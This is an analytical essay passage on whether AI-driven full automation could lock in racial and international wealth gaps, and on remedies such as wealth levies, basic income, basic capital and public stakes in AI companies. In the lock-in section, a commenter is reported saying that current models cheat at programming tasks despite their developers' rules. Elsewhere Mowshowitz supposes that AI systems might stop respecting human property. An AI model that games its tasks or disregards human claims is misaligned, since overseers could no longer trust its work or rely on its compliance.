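Táíwò expects the gap to return. He supports giving people money and land but thinks parts of the system must also change. His example is the Republic of New Afrika, an American group that demanded money and the withdrawal of the United States from five southern states. The group would then have negotiated with Indigenous people over the land.

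A reopened gap would not prove him right, because some economists expect one for other reasons. Aliprantis and his co-authors think unequal earnings would reopen it, and Boerma and Karabarbounis think pessimism about investing would. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need to compare families with similar earnings and assets. If one racial group still paid more for loans, received less for the same house or lost property more often to officials and courts, power would be the better explanation.

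Evidence suggests that both ownership and power matter. Derenoncourt and colleagues estimate that unequal starting wealth and incomes alone would have left the white-to-Black wealth ratio at about half its current level. They link the rest partly to exclusion and violence.

Past transfers of land have had mixed results. Formerly enslaved Haitians won independence from France in 1804 and took over the colony's land. In 1825 France sent warships and demanded 150 million francs, partly to compensate the former owners. Haiti borrowed from French banks to pay and did not clear the resulting debts until 1947. In South Korea, the government moved much of the farmland from landlords to tenants around 1950, and the landlords never regained their old position. The outcomes differed because South Korea's government, with American backing, protected the transfer.

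South Africa is the reverse case. Black South Africans gained political power in 1994 without a large transfer of assets, and wealth stayed concentrated. Táíwò could reply that economic power never changed hands.

### The dispute over the word "empire"

The historian Quinn Slobodian accepts much of the criticism of technology companies but thinks "empire" describes them poorly. In *Digital Bandung*, published in The Ideas Letter, he argues that writers use the word to mean total, centralised domination, which real empires seldom achieved. Those empires ruled through local middlemen, known as compradors, who profited from the arrangement, and they also traded, however unequally. If he is right, an account of why Kenyan data workers have so little protection should include the Kenyan officials and businesses that gain from the industry.

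Slobodian also points out that more than half of Americans have a stake in the big technology companies through shares, pensions or funds. He calls these users "digital creoles", whom the companies both exploit and enrich. This only partly weakens the contrast between colonisers and colonised within the United States, because White families are much more likely than Black families to own shares, so they are also more likely to benefit.

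Slobodian's strongest objection is that governments can still bargain with companies. Brazil took legal action against Elon Musk's platform X when it failed to comply with Brazilian law, and has been promoting domestic data centres. China blocked American platforms and built its own. The essay's title refers to the 1955 conference in Bandung, Indonesia, where newly independent Asian and African states tried to work together outside the two Cold War blocs. Slobodian sees room for something similar between refusing American technology and submitting to it. Tacheva and Ramasubramanian define empire as a network that includes Chinese companies, so his point about centralisation does not apply to them. But his examples of bargaining count against their claim that only complete transformation can work.

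### Former colonies that overtook their colonisers

Some former colonies are now richer than the countries that ruled them. Singapore's GDP per person is far above Britain's. Ireland's income per person is also above Britain's, even by the modified measure that removes most multinational profits. South Korea, a Japanese colony from 1910 to 1945, has passed Japan. A review in the journal *Mind*, *Reconsidering Reparations, by Olúfẹ́mi O. Táíwò*, finds that Táíwò gives no clear way to tell how much of such countries' wealth came from the Global Racial Empire and how much came in spite of it.

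These cases refute any claim that former colonies cannot rise, but they are weaker evidence against the argument that race shapes which ones do. Ireland's population is mostly white, Japan's empire was not European, and no country in sub-Saharan Africa has a higher average income than its former coloniser. Guyana, a former Dutch and British colony whose people are mostly of Indian and African descent, now has a higher GDP per person than Britain after adjusting for prices. Its wealth comes from oil, though, and foreign companies receive much of the income.

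The governments of South Korea and Singapore could set their own industrial policy, which supports the idea that power matters, but both countries also relied on foreign demand for what their workers made. Under full automation, a country with a capable government would still need capital, or a way to tax it.

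## What could make a gap permanent

Wide gaps have sometimes narrowed within decades. By Piketty's estimates, the richest 1% owned about 60% of French wealth just before the First World War and about 20% by 1970. Anyone who claims that a gap will be permanent has to explain why a similar fall could not happen again.

### What has broken up fortunes before

The historian Walter Scheidel argued in *The Great Leveler* (2017) that history's large falls in inequality came through mass warfare, revolution, state collapse or plague. Governments have also taxed large fortunes, most heavily around the world wars, and the top US estate tax rate was 77% from 1941 to 1976. In more stable times, heirs have squandered fortunes or divided them among many children, and new entrepreneurs have overtaken old owners.

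Even a very large shock does not always have a lasting effect on the families it hits. Ager, Boustan and Eriksson, in *The intergenerational effects of a large wealth shock*, followed white southern families after emancipation wiped out their wealth in enslaved people. Households that had owned more slaves in 1860 lost much more by 1870 than equally rich households that had owned fewer. Yet their sons had almost entirely caught up by 1900, and their grandsons completely by 1940. Ager and his co-authors think marriage and connections to other elite families may explain the recovery.

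These families lost much of their capital but kept their rank because contacts and good jobs still brought in money. Under full automation, they could no longer recover this way. Trammell and Patel expect that a family that wasted its fortune then would never recover, and neither would its heirs. Events that reset fortunes might become rarer, but the effects of any that still happened would last much longer.

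### Founders, advisers and heirs

New industries have displaced old owners without war. Landowners held most of the capital and much of the political power when the Industrial Revolution began, but within 100 to 200 years they had become a minor force. *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (2024), an essay on the blog beren.io, attributes this partly to the fact that factories, canals and railways earned far more than farmland, and most of the gains went to new firms. Landowners could have kept pace only by buying a share of every promising business, which is still impossible today.

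Trammell and Patel expect turnover among the wealthy to end "when the entrepreneurs are pieces of capital, owned and passed down". A founder with little money can now keep a large part of a company because investors need her ideas and work. If an AI system could found the company instead, investors would pay only for computing power and equipment, and the new fortune would go to people who already had money. For now, AI helps founders because a small team can do work that used to need many employees.

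Clever investors have also overtaken richer ones. Trammell and Patel think that will stop too, because everyone with the same budget will get the same AI advice. Some firms may start with valuable private knowledge, but it will go out of date. Equal returns would preserve existing inequality, because the ratio between two fortunes would stay the same. Rich investors may also keep better access to private companies, whose share of American corporate capital has risen from 8% in 2000 to 19%.

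Heirs could lose the power to squander an inheritance, because a trust can pay a family an income while forbidding it to spend the capital. English and American law traditionally stopped trusts from lasting much longer than a lifetime plus 21 years, but South Dakota abolished that limit in 1983, and many other states have since relaxed or dropped it. American law also makes charitable foundations pay out about 5% of their assets a year, but a foundation that earned 20% could still grow by 14% a year.

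Trusts last only as long as courts enforce them. Landowners in colonial Virginia used a device called entail to keep estates in one family for ever, and the state legislature abolished it in 1776.

Families might also keep dividing their fortunes among their children. If every fortune earns the same return, a couple with four children leaves each child half as much as an equally rich couple with two, however high the return. Families' wealth rankings would keep changing for as long as family sizes differed. But wealth would not spread widely, because some rich families would have few children or leave nearly everything to one.

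### How patient savers pull ahead

Once nearly all income comes from capital, a family's wealth grows at the rate of return multiplied by the share of that return it reinvests. Suppose three families start with equal wealth, earn a 20% annual return, and reinvest 50%, 80% and 95% of that return. Their wealth then grows by 10%, 16% and 19% a year. The table shows each family's share of their combined wealth.

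| Share of returns reinvested | At the start | After 20 years | After 50 years | After 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 33% | 11.5% | 1.5% | 0.04% |
| 80% | 33% | 33.2% | 21.5% | 7.2% |
| 95% | 33% | 55.3% | 77.0% | 92.7% |

Under full automation, heavy saving by the rich would no longer lower returns and raise wages enough to hold them back.

Differences in saving can also overturn a wealth ranking. If two families both earn 20% a year, and the richer one starts with six times the wealth but reinvests 60% of its return while the poorer one reinvests 90%, the poorer one catches up in about 34 years. The argument that today's owners will stay ahead therefore depends on the rich saving at least as large a share as everyone else. They have done so in the past, and a poor family has to spend most of its returns on living costs. But the families that start out richest may not save the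 largest share, and Trammell and Patel themselves expect only the thriftiest of them to end up with almost everything.

### The Kelly rule

How people handle risk also matters. Suppose a coin comes up heads 60% of the time, and anyone can bet on heads at even odds. Betting everything each time gives the highest average winnings, but the bettor loses everything at the first tail. In 1956 John Kelly, a researcher at Bell Labs, worked out what share of their money people should bet to make it grow fastest over many bets. For an even-money bet with a chance p of winning, the share is 2p − 1, which is 20% here.

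| Share of money bet each time | Average result of 100 bets, starting with $1,000 | Typical (median) result |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| 10% | $7,240 | $4,500 |
| 20% (Kelly) | $50,500 | $7,490 |
| 40% | $2.2 million | $783 |
| 60% | $83.5 million | $0.21 |

The averages in the bottom rows come from a tiny number of extremely lucky people. Almost everyone who bets that much loses nearly everything.

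Trammell and Patel apply this to the whole economy. If everyone saves the same share of their income and can buy the same investments, the people who invest roughly as Kelly recommended will almost certainly end up owning almost everything. Investors who take too little risk fall behind, and most who take too much lose nearly all their money.

This result applies to the very long run. A typical Kelly bettor in the example would need about 430 bets to become nine times as rich as someone who always bet 10%, so differences in saving would probably matter much sooner. The result also depends on its assumptions. The economist Robin Hanson, in *Dreamtime Finance* on Overcoming Bias, quotes research in which Kelly's is the only strategy that rivals cannot displace once it dominates a market, but the investors in that model must stick to fixed strategies. *The Growth of Relative Wealth and the Kelly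 Criterion* (Lo, Orr and Zhang, 2017) finds that for people who want to be richer than others, the rule is best only under certain conditions.

Trammell and Patel advise people who are not already very rich to take unusually large risks. Most would lose their money, but Trammell and Patel see no other way for them to catch up. Although gambling can change one family's position, it can hardly change a whole group's. A family that starts with $36,800, the median wealth of Black households, and makes only fair bets has at most a one-in-nine chance of reaching the white median of $332,100. Other people's losses would match each winner's gain, so if those people were also Black, the group's average wealth would not change.

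### When nobody needs workers

Workers have won rights partly because employers and governments needed them. In 1941 the labour leader A. Philip Randolph threatened to bring 100,000 Black marchers to Washington while American factories were preparing for war, and President Roosevelt responded by banning discrimination in the defence industries. South Africa's mines and factories could not run without Black workers, and after a wave of strikes in the 1970s the apartheid government legalised Black trade unions in 1979.

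Full automation would remove this kind of leverage. The Oxford economist Jean-Paul Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, argues that owners, skilled people and workers have always depended on one another, and that advanced AI and robots would end that dependence. Rich countries built welfare states partly to prevent socialist revolutions. If a country's output and military strength no longer depended on its population, the people in power would have less reason to pay for public schools or a basic income.

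Carvalho also describes how mass unemployment could weaken governments. It would cut income tax revenue just as more people needed support, so governments would have to rely on taxing AI companies, which could then demand a say in how the money was spent. A dominant company could punish a government or a rival by withdrawing its AI, much as striking workers withdraw their labour. If powerful AI turned out to be cheap to build, companies would have much less of this power, but people would still lose bargaining power as workers.

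Carvalho calls this outcome a "tail risk", meaning unlikely but very harmful. He also thinks it could prevent the rapid growth that optimists expect from AI. He cites the devastation of indigenous societies under colonialism as the precedent, rather than earlier waves of automation.

Revolution could become harder too. In Petrograd in 1917, soldiers ordered to fire on demonstrators joined them instead, and the tsar fell within days. A government with obedient robot soldiers would not face that danger.

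Work has never been the only source of political power, though. Retired people in rich democracies do no paid work, yet governments spend heavily on their pensions because retirees vote. Oil states suggest that who benefits from new wealth depends on who controls the government when the money arrives. Norway was already a democracy when it struck oil in 1969, and the public has shared widely in the proceeds. Equatorial Guinea was a dictatorship when it began exporting oil in the 1990s, and its ruling family has grown very rich while most of the population has stayed poor.

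Trammell and Patel think democracy could survive full automation. They accept that industrial workers gained the vote partly because the economy needed them, but they argue that the ability to cause destruction can also give people power. AI may make it easier for ordinary people to do enormous damage, for example with engineered viruses, so rulers might still have to take them into account. They also argue that a society could deliberately maintain a balance of power that it used to get as a by-product of work, just as people started going to the gym when physical work no longer kept them fit.

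The weakness of this argument is that if a government feared its citizens' viruses, it would have a strong reason to watch those citizens closely and repress them. The AI researcher Jan Kulveit replied that threats of violence would stop working as machines took over the functions of the state, and the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz agrees in *Dos Capital*. Votes, courts and constitutions are a better basis for Trammell and Patel's hope, and these would need to be secure before people lost their economic leverage.

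### Institutions that AI could hold stable

No government has ever been able to preserve a hierarchy forever, because rulers die, their successors have different goals, officials become disloyal and outsiders invade. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue in *AGI and Lock-in* that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do intellectual work at least as well as people, could remove each of these obstacles.

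An institution run by AI could keep an exact record of its goals in many places and correct any copying errors. The record could be much richer than a written constitution, because it could include AI systems that understood what the founders wanted. Centuries later, the institution could restart an original copy of one of these systems to judge a case that nobody had foreseen. It could also test each new generation of AI against the old one before giving it power. It would still have outside enemies, so it would need to be stronger than all of them together.

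Finnveden and his co-authors conclude that if most of the world's economic and military powers agreed to create such an institution, it could pursue its goals for millions of years, and perhaps trillions. They don't claim that this is likely. It would also require AI that reliably does what the institution's founders intended. A commenter on the post *On Owning Galaxies* objects that today's models cheat at programming tasks despite their developers' written rules.

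Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* argues that two other sources of upheaval could disappear. Once people have invented every important technology, no new one can overturn the existing order. If defending a star system were much easier than attacking it, whoever settled it first could keep it.

The same technology could hold almost any arrangement in place. An institution of this kind could permanently protect the richest families' property or guarantee everyone an equal share. Lock-in therefore endangers people at the bottom mainly if it happens before their position improves.

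### One country outgrowing all the others

Between countries, the gap could become permanent by a different route. Tom Davidson, in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), asks whether the leader in AI could come to produce almost everything without attacking anyone. Countries at the technological frontier have tended to grow at fairly steady rates, which keeps their relative sizes the same. If output could buy more AI workers and robots, which then produced more output, growth might keep speeding up, and larger economies would grow faster than smaller ones. In the simplest version,

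Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t),

where Y₀ is an economy's starting size, t is time in years and k sets the speed. Suppose two blocs that do not trade with each other start with 60% and 40% of world output, and k is 0.001 when output is measured in percentage points of the starting total.

| Year | Larger bloc's output | Smaller bloc's output | Larger bloc's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 40 | 60% |
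| 10 | 150 | 67 | 69% |
| 15 | 600 | 100 | 86% |
| 16.5 | 6,000 | 118 | 98% |

The formula makes the larger bloc's output infinite shortly afterwards, which is impossible. Growth would therefore have to slow at some point, but Davidson's argument requires only that growth speeds up for long enough.

Because countries trade, a single country would need more than half of world output to outgrow all the others combined. The United States has about a quarter. Davidson notes that Britain's share of world output grew eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and estimates that a comparable rise would take the United States to about 70%. The United States and its allies together already have more than half.

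The objection Davidson finds most convincing is that other countries would copy the leader's technology. An American AI company would earn most by selling its services abroad, where most of the world's factories and workers are. AI systems would then teach German workers to build advanced robots in German factories, and the new machines would spread around the world. Stopping this would take a determined government effort, such as much broader export controls on AI chips than today's. He is unsure whether any government would make that effort.

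He thinks space could turn a temporary lead into a permanent one. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth. If one country produced 90% of world output when it became possible to collect the rest, it might claim 90% of that energy. Other countries would not gain that share by copying its technology later.

Davidson's scenario would replace the present ranking of countries with one in which a single country or bloc is far above everyone else. Japan and Nigeria could both be among the countries left behind. Poor countries, which start with little output and few chips, would still be near the bottom.

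### Whether today's owners would stay owners

Most of these arguments assume that people who own capital now will still own it after a transformation larger than the Industrial Revolution. Mowshowitz points out that Trammell and Patel assume, without saying so, that humans remain the main owners of capital, that they keep control of decisions AI systems make far better than they do, and that courts respect property claims of any size, even over galaxies. He thinks growing inequality would follow from "basic math" if these conditions held, but he doubts that they would.

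He argues that if AI systems could own property, they would earn the best returns and end up with nearly all property. If the law barred them from owning it, they might find it hard to do business, or might stop respecting human property. He adds that groups with a lot of wealth and little power have often had their wealth taken from them. In 1921, for example, a white mob destroyed the prosperous Black district of Greenwood in Tulsa, Oklahoma, and insurers refused to pay most of the claims.

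The essay on beren.io explains how owners could lose out even if everyone obeyed the law. Suppose newcomers, in this case AI systems, take 1% of the owners' remaining share of the economy in each round of growth. After 69 rounds, the original owners have half the share they started with. If newcomers take half each time, the owners have about 3% of their original share after five rounds. Faster growth would bring the rounds closer together. White Americans might still own more than Black Americans, but both groups would own a shrinking part of the economy.

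The blogger Scott Alexander raises other doubts about permanence in Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*. He considers that AI might overturn property relations entirely, but he is not optimistic that it would share everything out, because companies and governments will want AI to obey them. He thinks it "pretty likely" that governments will intervene, since voters who tolerate rich entrepreneurs now may not tolerate immortal, unemployed billionaires. A tax high enough to make large fortunes grow more slowly than the economy would eventually produce equality.

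Alexander also thinks the threat to ordinary people's living standards is small. In Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 415*, he calculates that if the economy grew 100-fold, $25,000 in shares would become $2.5 million, and that someone with no savings could live as well as today if charities and governments redistributed 1% of wealth. He admits that relative inequality could still be permanent. His example works much better for people who own shares than for those who own only a home. Trammell and Patel expect an ordinary house to gain little from automation, and housing makes up most of Black households' assets.

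He thinks property might survive. In a reply to *On Owning Galaxies*, which attributes this idea to "a huge lack of imagination for the future", he defends it as one scenario among many. Companies might train AI to follow the law and serve its users, and events might move too fast for anyone to replace the existing system.

Critics of the case for permanence point out that the courts and police that enforce trusts and share certificates also collect taxes. If AI changes society so much that governments can no longer tax, it is hard to see why property deeds from 2026 would still count. If the old legal order survives, governments can still redistribute wealth. Today's owners would stay ahead permanently only if the state kept protecting their property and never taxed it heavily, which would most likely happen if the owners controlled the state.

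### Families can stay in place while racial averages move

A ranking of races depends on who belongs to which race, and the economic models don't guarantee that this stays fixed. Suppose 88 white people own 6 units of wealth each and 12 Black people own 1 unit each. Two of the Black people marry white people, which is close to the rate for Black newlyweds in the United States, and everyone else marries within their group. Each couple has two children and splits its wealth equally between them. The four children of the mixed couples inherit 3.5 units each, and the size of the racial gap in their generation depends on how statisticians classify them.

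| Children of mixed couples count as | White average | Black average | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 6.0 | 1.7 | 3.5 |
| White | 5.9 | 1.0 | 5.9 |
| A separate group | 6.0 | 1.0 | 6.0 |

No family has gained or lost anything except through marriage. The first row also depends on rich people marrying poor people. If the white spouses in the mixed couples owned only 1 unit each, all four children would inherit 1 unit and the ratio would stay at about 6, whichever group the children were counted in. People tend to marry others with similar wealth and education, and marriage may be how former slaveholding families recovered their position. Intermarriage can therefore blur a racial boundary while the richest families keep their position.

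The Pew Research Center found that 17% of American newlyweds in 2015 had a spouse of another race or ethnicity, up from 3% in 1967, the year the Supreme Court struck down the remaining state bans on interracial marriage. Racial categories have also changed. The 2020 US census counted 33.8 million multiracial people, compared with 9 million in 2010, but much of the increase came from changes in how the Census Bureau asked the question and coded the answers. In 2024 the federal government approved a separate category for people of Middle Eastern or North African origin, whom it had previously counted as white. In Brazil's 2022 census, more people described themselves as mixed-race than as white.

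Migration changes averages in the same way. About one in ten Black Americans is an immigrant, and the wealth they bring changes the group's average without making anyone else richer or poorer. If the richest tenth of South Africans moved to London with their 86% of the country's wealth, average wealth in South Africa would fall by 84%, although nobody would have become poorer. Full automation would give rich countries less reason to admit workers, but wouldn't weaken their reasons to admit owners of capital.

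Racial hierarchy would not necessarily fade, because governments can fix racial categories by law, as they have before. Virginia's Racial Integrity Act of 1924 defined white people as those with no known non-white ancestry, with a small exception for Native American ancestry, and made it a crime for them to marry anyone else. A lasting AI-run institution could enforce such a law far more thoroughly than Virginia's clerks did. A racial hierarchy can also survive changes in its boundaries if new groups join the top while Black people stay at the bottom. But racial categories would become permanent only if people kept choosing to maintain them, whereas a fortune in a trust can grow without anyone thinking about race.

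### The version of the claim that survives

The case that a gap could become permanent is strongest for large fortunes. If machines replaced nearly all labour, property law survived and governments did not tax wealth heavily, most of the old ways of overtaking a rich family would disappear. The richest and most patient families would pull away from everyone else, though these might not be today's richest families.

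The countries at the bottom would be easier to predict than those at the top. A country with little capital would have no cheap labour to sell and no strong claim on other countries' taxes. The order among rich countries could change completely, depending on who led in AI and how fast the technology spread.

Full automation would probably make the gap in average wealth between white and Black Americans last much longer, because it would fix the relative positions of families whose ancestors had very unequal opportunities. But calling the gap permanent would also require predicting that, for as long as the family fortunes lasted, no majority would manage to tax them and people would keep drawing the same racial lines.

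## Spreading ownership: wealth funds, dividends and capital grants

If a majority did tax large fortunes, it could share out the income from capital without changing who owns it, or spread the ownership itself. Someone without wages might receive the same amount each month either way. But an owner also has some say in what companies do, and a later government would probably find it harder to take away people's assets than to cut a payment.

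### A levy shared equally

Suppose, as a rounded version of the American racial wealth gap, that 13% of people have average wealth of 1 and the other 87% have average wealth of 6, for an overall average of 5.35. If the government takes 20% of all wealth and divides it equally, each person receives 1.07. The poorer group then has an average of 0.8 + 1.07 = 1.87 and the richer group 4.8 + 1.07 = 5.87. The ratio falls from 6 to about 3.1, although the rule treats everyone alike, because people in the poorer group pay less on average and receive the same grant.

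After any one-off transfer, the gap would reopen if the two groups' wealth grew at different rates. If white Americans kept their recent 0.65-point advantage in capital gains, the ratio would return to 6 in about 100 years.

A small annual levy does more. If the government takes 2% of all wealth each year and shares it equally, each group's distance from the average shrinks by 2% a year. Leaving out growth that both groups share, after t years the poorer group has 5.35 − 4.35 × 0.98ᵗ and the richer group has 5.35 + 0.65 × 0.98ᵗ. This assumes that people save the whole payment and everyone earns the same return. The table also shows what happens if they save less.

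| Years of a 2% levy | Ratio if people save all of the payment | Ratio if they save half | Ratio if they spend it all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| 25 | 2.1 | 3.0 | 6.0 |
| 50 | 1.5 | 2.1 | 6.0 |
| 100 | 1.1 | 1.5 | 6.0 |

If people spend the whole payment, the wealth ratio does not change, because the levy takes the same percentage of wealth from both groups. The poorer group still gains income. With a 20% return on capital and no wages, the ratio of the groups' incomes after the levy and the payment would be about 4.1 instead of 6.

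A yearly levy can also limit the wealth gap when returns are unequal. If people saved their payments but white wealth kept its 0.65-point advantage in returns, the wealth ratio would settle at about 1.3.

### Basic income and basic capital

A universal basic income (UBI) is a regular cash payment to everyone. Growiec and colleagues report that trials have generally found better well-being and little loss of work, but that no country has adopted a UBI permanently. One trial, in Finland, gave 2,000 unemployed people €560 a month for two years. The trials are a limited guide to full automation because they took place in economies where most people could still earn wages.

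The effect of a UBI on inequality depends on who pays for it. Under full automation, a 20% tax on capital income, with the revenue shared equally, would cut the income ratio in the example from 6 to 3.1, and a 50% tax would cut it to 1.8. The wealth ratio would stay at 6 unless people saved their payments.

Universal basic capital (UBC) gives everyone a stake in productive assets. In the economist Mark Garman's version, large companies would transfer part of their shares to a public fund, which would issue equal "supershares" to everyone. Growiec and colleagues stress that people must not be able to sell or accumulate such stakes, or ownership would concentrate again. In 1992, for example, Russia's government gave nearly every citizen a voucher for shares in state companies. Many people sold theirs cheaply, and a small group of businessmen came to control much of Russian industry.

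UBC also grows automatically as capital grows. A UBI fixed in dollars would soon become trivial in a fast-growing economy, so the law would have to tie it to capital income. Growiec and colleagues expect owners to lobby for a UBI that grows more slowly. They compare policies after full automation as follows.

| Policy | Inequality of income | Inequality of ownership |
|---|---|---|
| Universal basic capital | Falls | Falls |
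| Tax on capital, including computing hardware, paid out as UBI | Falls | Unchanged |
| Sale of permits to build robots and computing hardware, paid out as UBI | Falls | Unchanged |
| Tax on land or energy, paid out as UBI | Falls, but less reliably | Unchanged |
| Tax on consumption, paid out as UBI | Falls, but less reliably | Unchanged |
| Tax on AI software, paid out as UBI | Unchanged in the long run | Unchanged |

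The tax on AI software fails in the model because software's share of income eventually shrinks to nothing. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, proposes that governments cap the number of robots and chips, sell permits to build them and pay the proceeds to citizens. This works like a tax on capital but is harder to evade, because companies pay before they build.

The framework gives the direction of each effect but not its size. It also assumes that AI stays under human control and mostly leaves out how each policy would change saving.

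### What to tax

Rich countries raise most of their revenue from wages and some from consumption. Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public finance in the age of AI*, ask what would replace it. In their model, the most that a tax on wages can raise, as a share of national output, is

s / (1 + εs),

where s is the labour share and ε measures how much less people work when their take-home pay falls. If ε is 0.5, the maximum is 46% of output when the labour share is 60%, and 10% of output when the labour share is 10%. American taxes of all kinds now raise about 25% of output. Once the labour share fell below about 29%, no tax on wages could raise that much.

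Korinek and Lockwood recommend taxing consumption instead and sharing the revenue equally. A constant consumption tax does not discourage saving, because people pay the same rate whenever they spend. In an economy without wages, a tax at rate τ has the same effect on what people can buy as a single levy of τ / (1 + τ) on their starting wealth. A permanent 25% tax is therefore equivalent to the 20% levy in the example, and would cut the racial gap in spending power from 6 to about 3.1. Evasion would limit how high the rate could go. If consumption taxes could not raise enough, Korinek and Lockwood would also tax ordinary returns on capital. They favour taxing monopoly profits heavily in any case.

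According to the disclosure accompanying Korinek and Lockwood's paper, Korinek holds an unpaid position on an advisory council at the AI company Anthropic, which had no input into the analysis. In *Discussion of Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood*, Weinzierl (2025) compares the coming change to the modern income tax and value added tax, which governments introduced, "sometimes belatedly", after the economy had shifted.

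A consumption tax doesn't reduce a fortune until its owner spends it. Trammell and Patel therefore argue for taxing capital itself, at rates that rise with wealth, because only that would keep economic power widely spread. The tax does not have to take the whole return on capital. In the earlier example of three families, a yearly tax of about 2.5% on the wealth of the family that reinvested 95% of its returns would stop it from pulling ahead of the one that reinvested 80%.

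The main drawback is slower growth. Trammell and Patel expect the slowdown to be much larger after full automation, when saving drives growth. Suppose capital earns 20% a year and owners reinvest 80% of that, so the economy grows by 16%. If the government taxed capital income at 25% and gave the money to people who spent all of it, growth would drop to 12%. After 20 years the economy would be half the size it would have been without the tax. But a person with no capital would receive a quarter of the average income instead of nothing. If recipients saved the same share of their income as owners do, growth would not slow.

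Trammell and Patel think a tax on large inheritances would do less harm to saving. People seem to care less about what they leave to heirs than about their own future spending, and they would have spent around half of what they leave if they had lived longer. Trammell and Patel suggest combining the tax with subsidies for small inheritances. To hold back the 95% savers in the example, an inheritance tax would have to take about 54% once every 30 years. The US estate tax takes 40%, but only above $15 million per person, and families can use trusts to shield part of their wealth from it for generations.

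They also suggest requiring rich people to spend a minimum share of their wealth each year, as American foundations must. That amounts to a 100% tax on saving above a certain level.

Twelve of the mostly rich countries in the OECD taxed net wealth in 1990, but only four did in 2017, partly because owners moved their money abroad and governments granted many exemptions. In the United States, a federal wealth tax might also be unconstitutional, because the Constitution requires Congress to divide any "direct" tax among the states by population.

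While people still work, taxes might have to fall on well-paid workers too. In Jackson and Kanik's model, the government taxes people who can build AI and pays those whom AI replaces. If the government only wants to protect the replaced workers' old living standard, the tax rate rises at first and then falls, because AI makes the economy richer. If it wants to preserve their share of the economy, the rate has to keep rising, which makes this goal much more expensive.

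### Norway and Alaska

A public wealth fund holds investments that a government owns on behalf of its citizens. Norway taxes oil companies' profits at 78% and puts its oil revenue into a fund worth about $2 trillion, or roughly $350,000 for each Norwegian. The fund invests only abroad and may not own more than 10% of any listed company's voting shares. Norway pays no dividend to individuals, but its government may spend about 3% of the fund a year on public services. This gives residents a valuable claim on the world's capital even if they own none themselves.

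Since 1982, Alaska has paid nearly every resident, including children, an equal yearly dividend from a fund it built with oil revenue. The fund holds more than $80 billion, over $100,000 per resident, but the 2025 dividend was only $1,000.

Alaska's dividend is the longest test of an unconditional payment. The economists Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu compared Alaska with a weighted mix of other states that had followed similar trends before the payments began. They found that the payments had no effect on the share of people in work but raised part-time work by 1.8 percentage points. This is good evidence that small payments do not make people stop working, though a payment large enough to live on could have a different effect.

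Lorenz Kueng found that Alaskan households in his data spent only about 25 cents of each dividend dollar on everyday goods and services in the quarter when it arrived, and that richer households spent a larger share than poorer ones. His main data came from users of a personal finance website, who may be unusually careful with money, and what they had saved after three months may have been spent later. A family that relied on the dividend for food and rent would have to spend it.

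The evidence on inequality is mixed. Matthew Berman found that Alaska's dividend substantially reduced poverty among rural Indigenous families, though the effect shrank over time. Adam Kozminski and Jungho Baek found that the dividend increased income inequality in the state, perhaps because richer residents were more likely to invest it. Their result rests on one state's history, in which oil prices affected both the economy and the fund, so it is hard to know how much of the increase the dividend caused.

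### Public stakes in AI companies

Several proposals from 2026 would apply the same idea to AI. In June, Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill to give the public half of the largest AI companies through a sovereign wealth fund, according to his office (*Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*). A one-time 50% tax on the companies' stock would finance the fund, Newsday reported. The bill covers AI companies with more than $200 million in yearly sales, according to Fortune (2026). Sanders estimates that the fund would be worth $7 trillion and could pay every American $1,000 a year from a 5% dividend. The bill has not become law.

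Five percent of $7 trillion is $350 billion, or about $1,000 per person, but the companies may not be able to pay that much. Zuckerman notes in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?* that Anthropic and OpenAI are struggling to become profitable. The fund could sell shares instead, but it would then shrink unless share prices rose.

The fund would also do little to narrow the racial wealth gap at first, because it would be worth only roughly 4% of American households' wealth. If the tax fell on each group in proportion to its wealth and everyone counted an equal share of the fund as their own, the ratio in the example would fall from 6 to about 5.1. The effect would grow if AI companies came to own much more of the economy, which is why Korinek and Lockwood describe public stakes as insurance. The stakes gain value if AI replaces workers and wage tax revenue disappears, and if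 AI disappoints they earn little but governments can still tax wages.

OpenAI has proposed a much smaller public fund, which it would start by donating between 1 and 5% of its shares, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Proposes Handing Over Up To 5% Stake To US Government*. At the $850 billion valuation in Stan (2026), *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%*, a 5% stake would be worth about $125 per American. Stan adds that President Trump, whose administration has already taken stakes in Intel and IBM, was interested in public ownership of AI companies, but that no legal mechanism for it existed.

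A July survey found that 69% of Americans would support making AI companies put half their stock into a public fund (Stanciuc, 2026, *69% of Americans back public ownership of big AI firms*). This is weak evidence of how they would vote after a campaign against the idea, because the question offered them a share of other people's companies.

Critics worry about how owning AI companies would affect the government. Abdullahi (2026), in *OpenAI Discusses Giving US Government 5% Stake, Report Says*, raises the conflict of interest in regulating a company that the state partly owns. Kimball (2026), in *Bernie Sanders wants the government to own AI companies*, objects that the state would have a reason never to let the companies fail. Sanders's plan would also create a seven-member commission, nominated by the president and confirmed by the Senate, with influence that the Washington Examiner calls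 sweeping in *Sanders AI plan would create seven-member commission with vast influence over economy*. Zuckerman suspects that AI companies may want the government as a shareholder to protect them from regulation.

Supporters think this influence is part of the benefit. Wilkins and Tucker (2026) argue in *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy* that critics overlook the "civic dividends" of public stakes. Limits like those on Norway's fund would avoid most of the conflict, but small stakes in thousands of companies would give the public almost no control over AI. A government has to choose between avoiding the conflict and gaining control, and a broad fund is safer for reducing income gaps. If Growiec and colleagues are right about software's share of income, a fund that held only software companies would own the wrong assets.

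Cameron (2026), in *Silicon Valley Socialism*, a personal newsletter, argues that AI companies are a poor match for the oil industries behind the Norwegian and Alaskan funds. The public already owned the oil in both places, whereas Sanders's bill would take shares from their current owners. That makes the bill a tax on wealth, with the same political and legal obstacles as other wealth taxes.

### Child accounts and baby bonds

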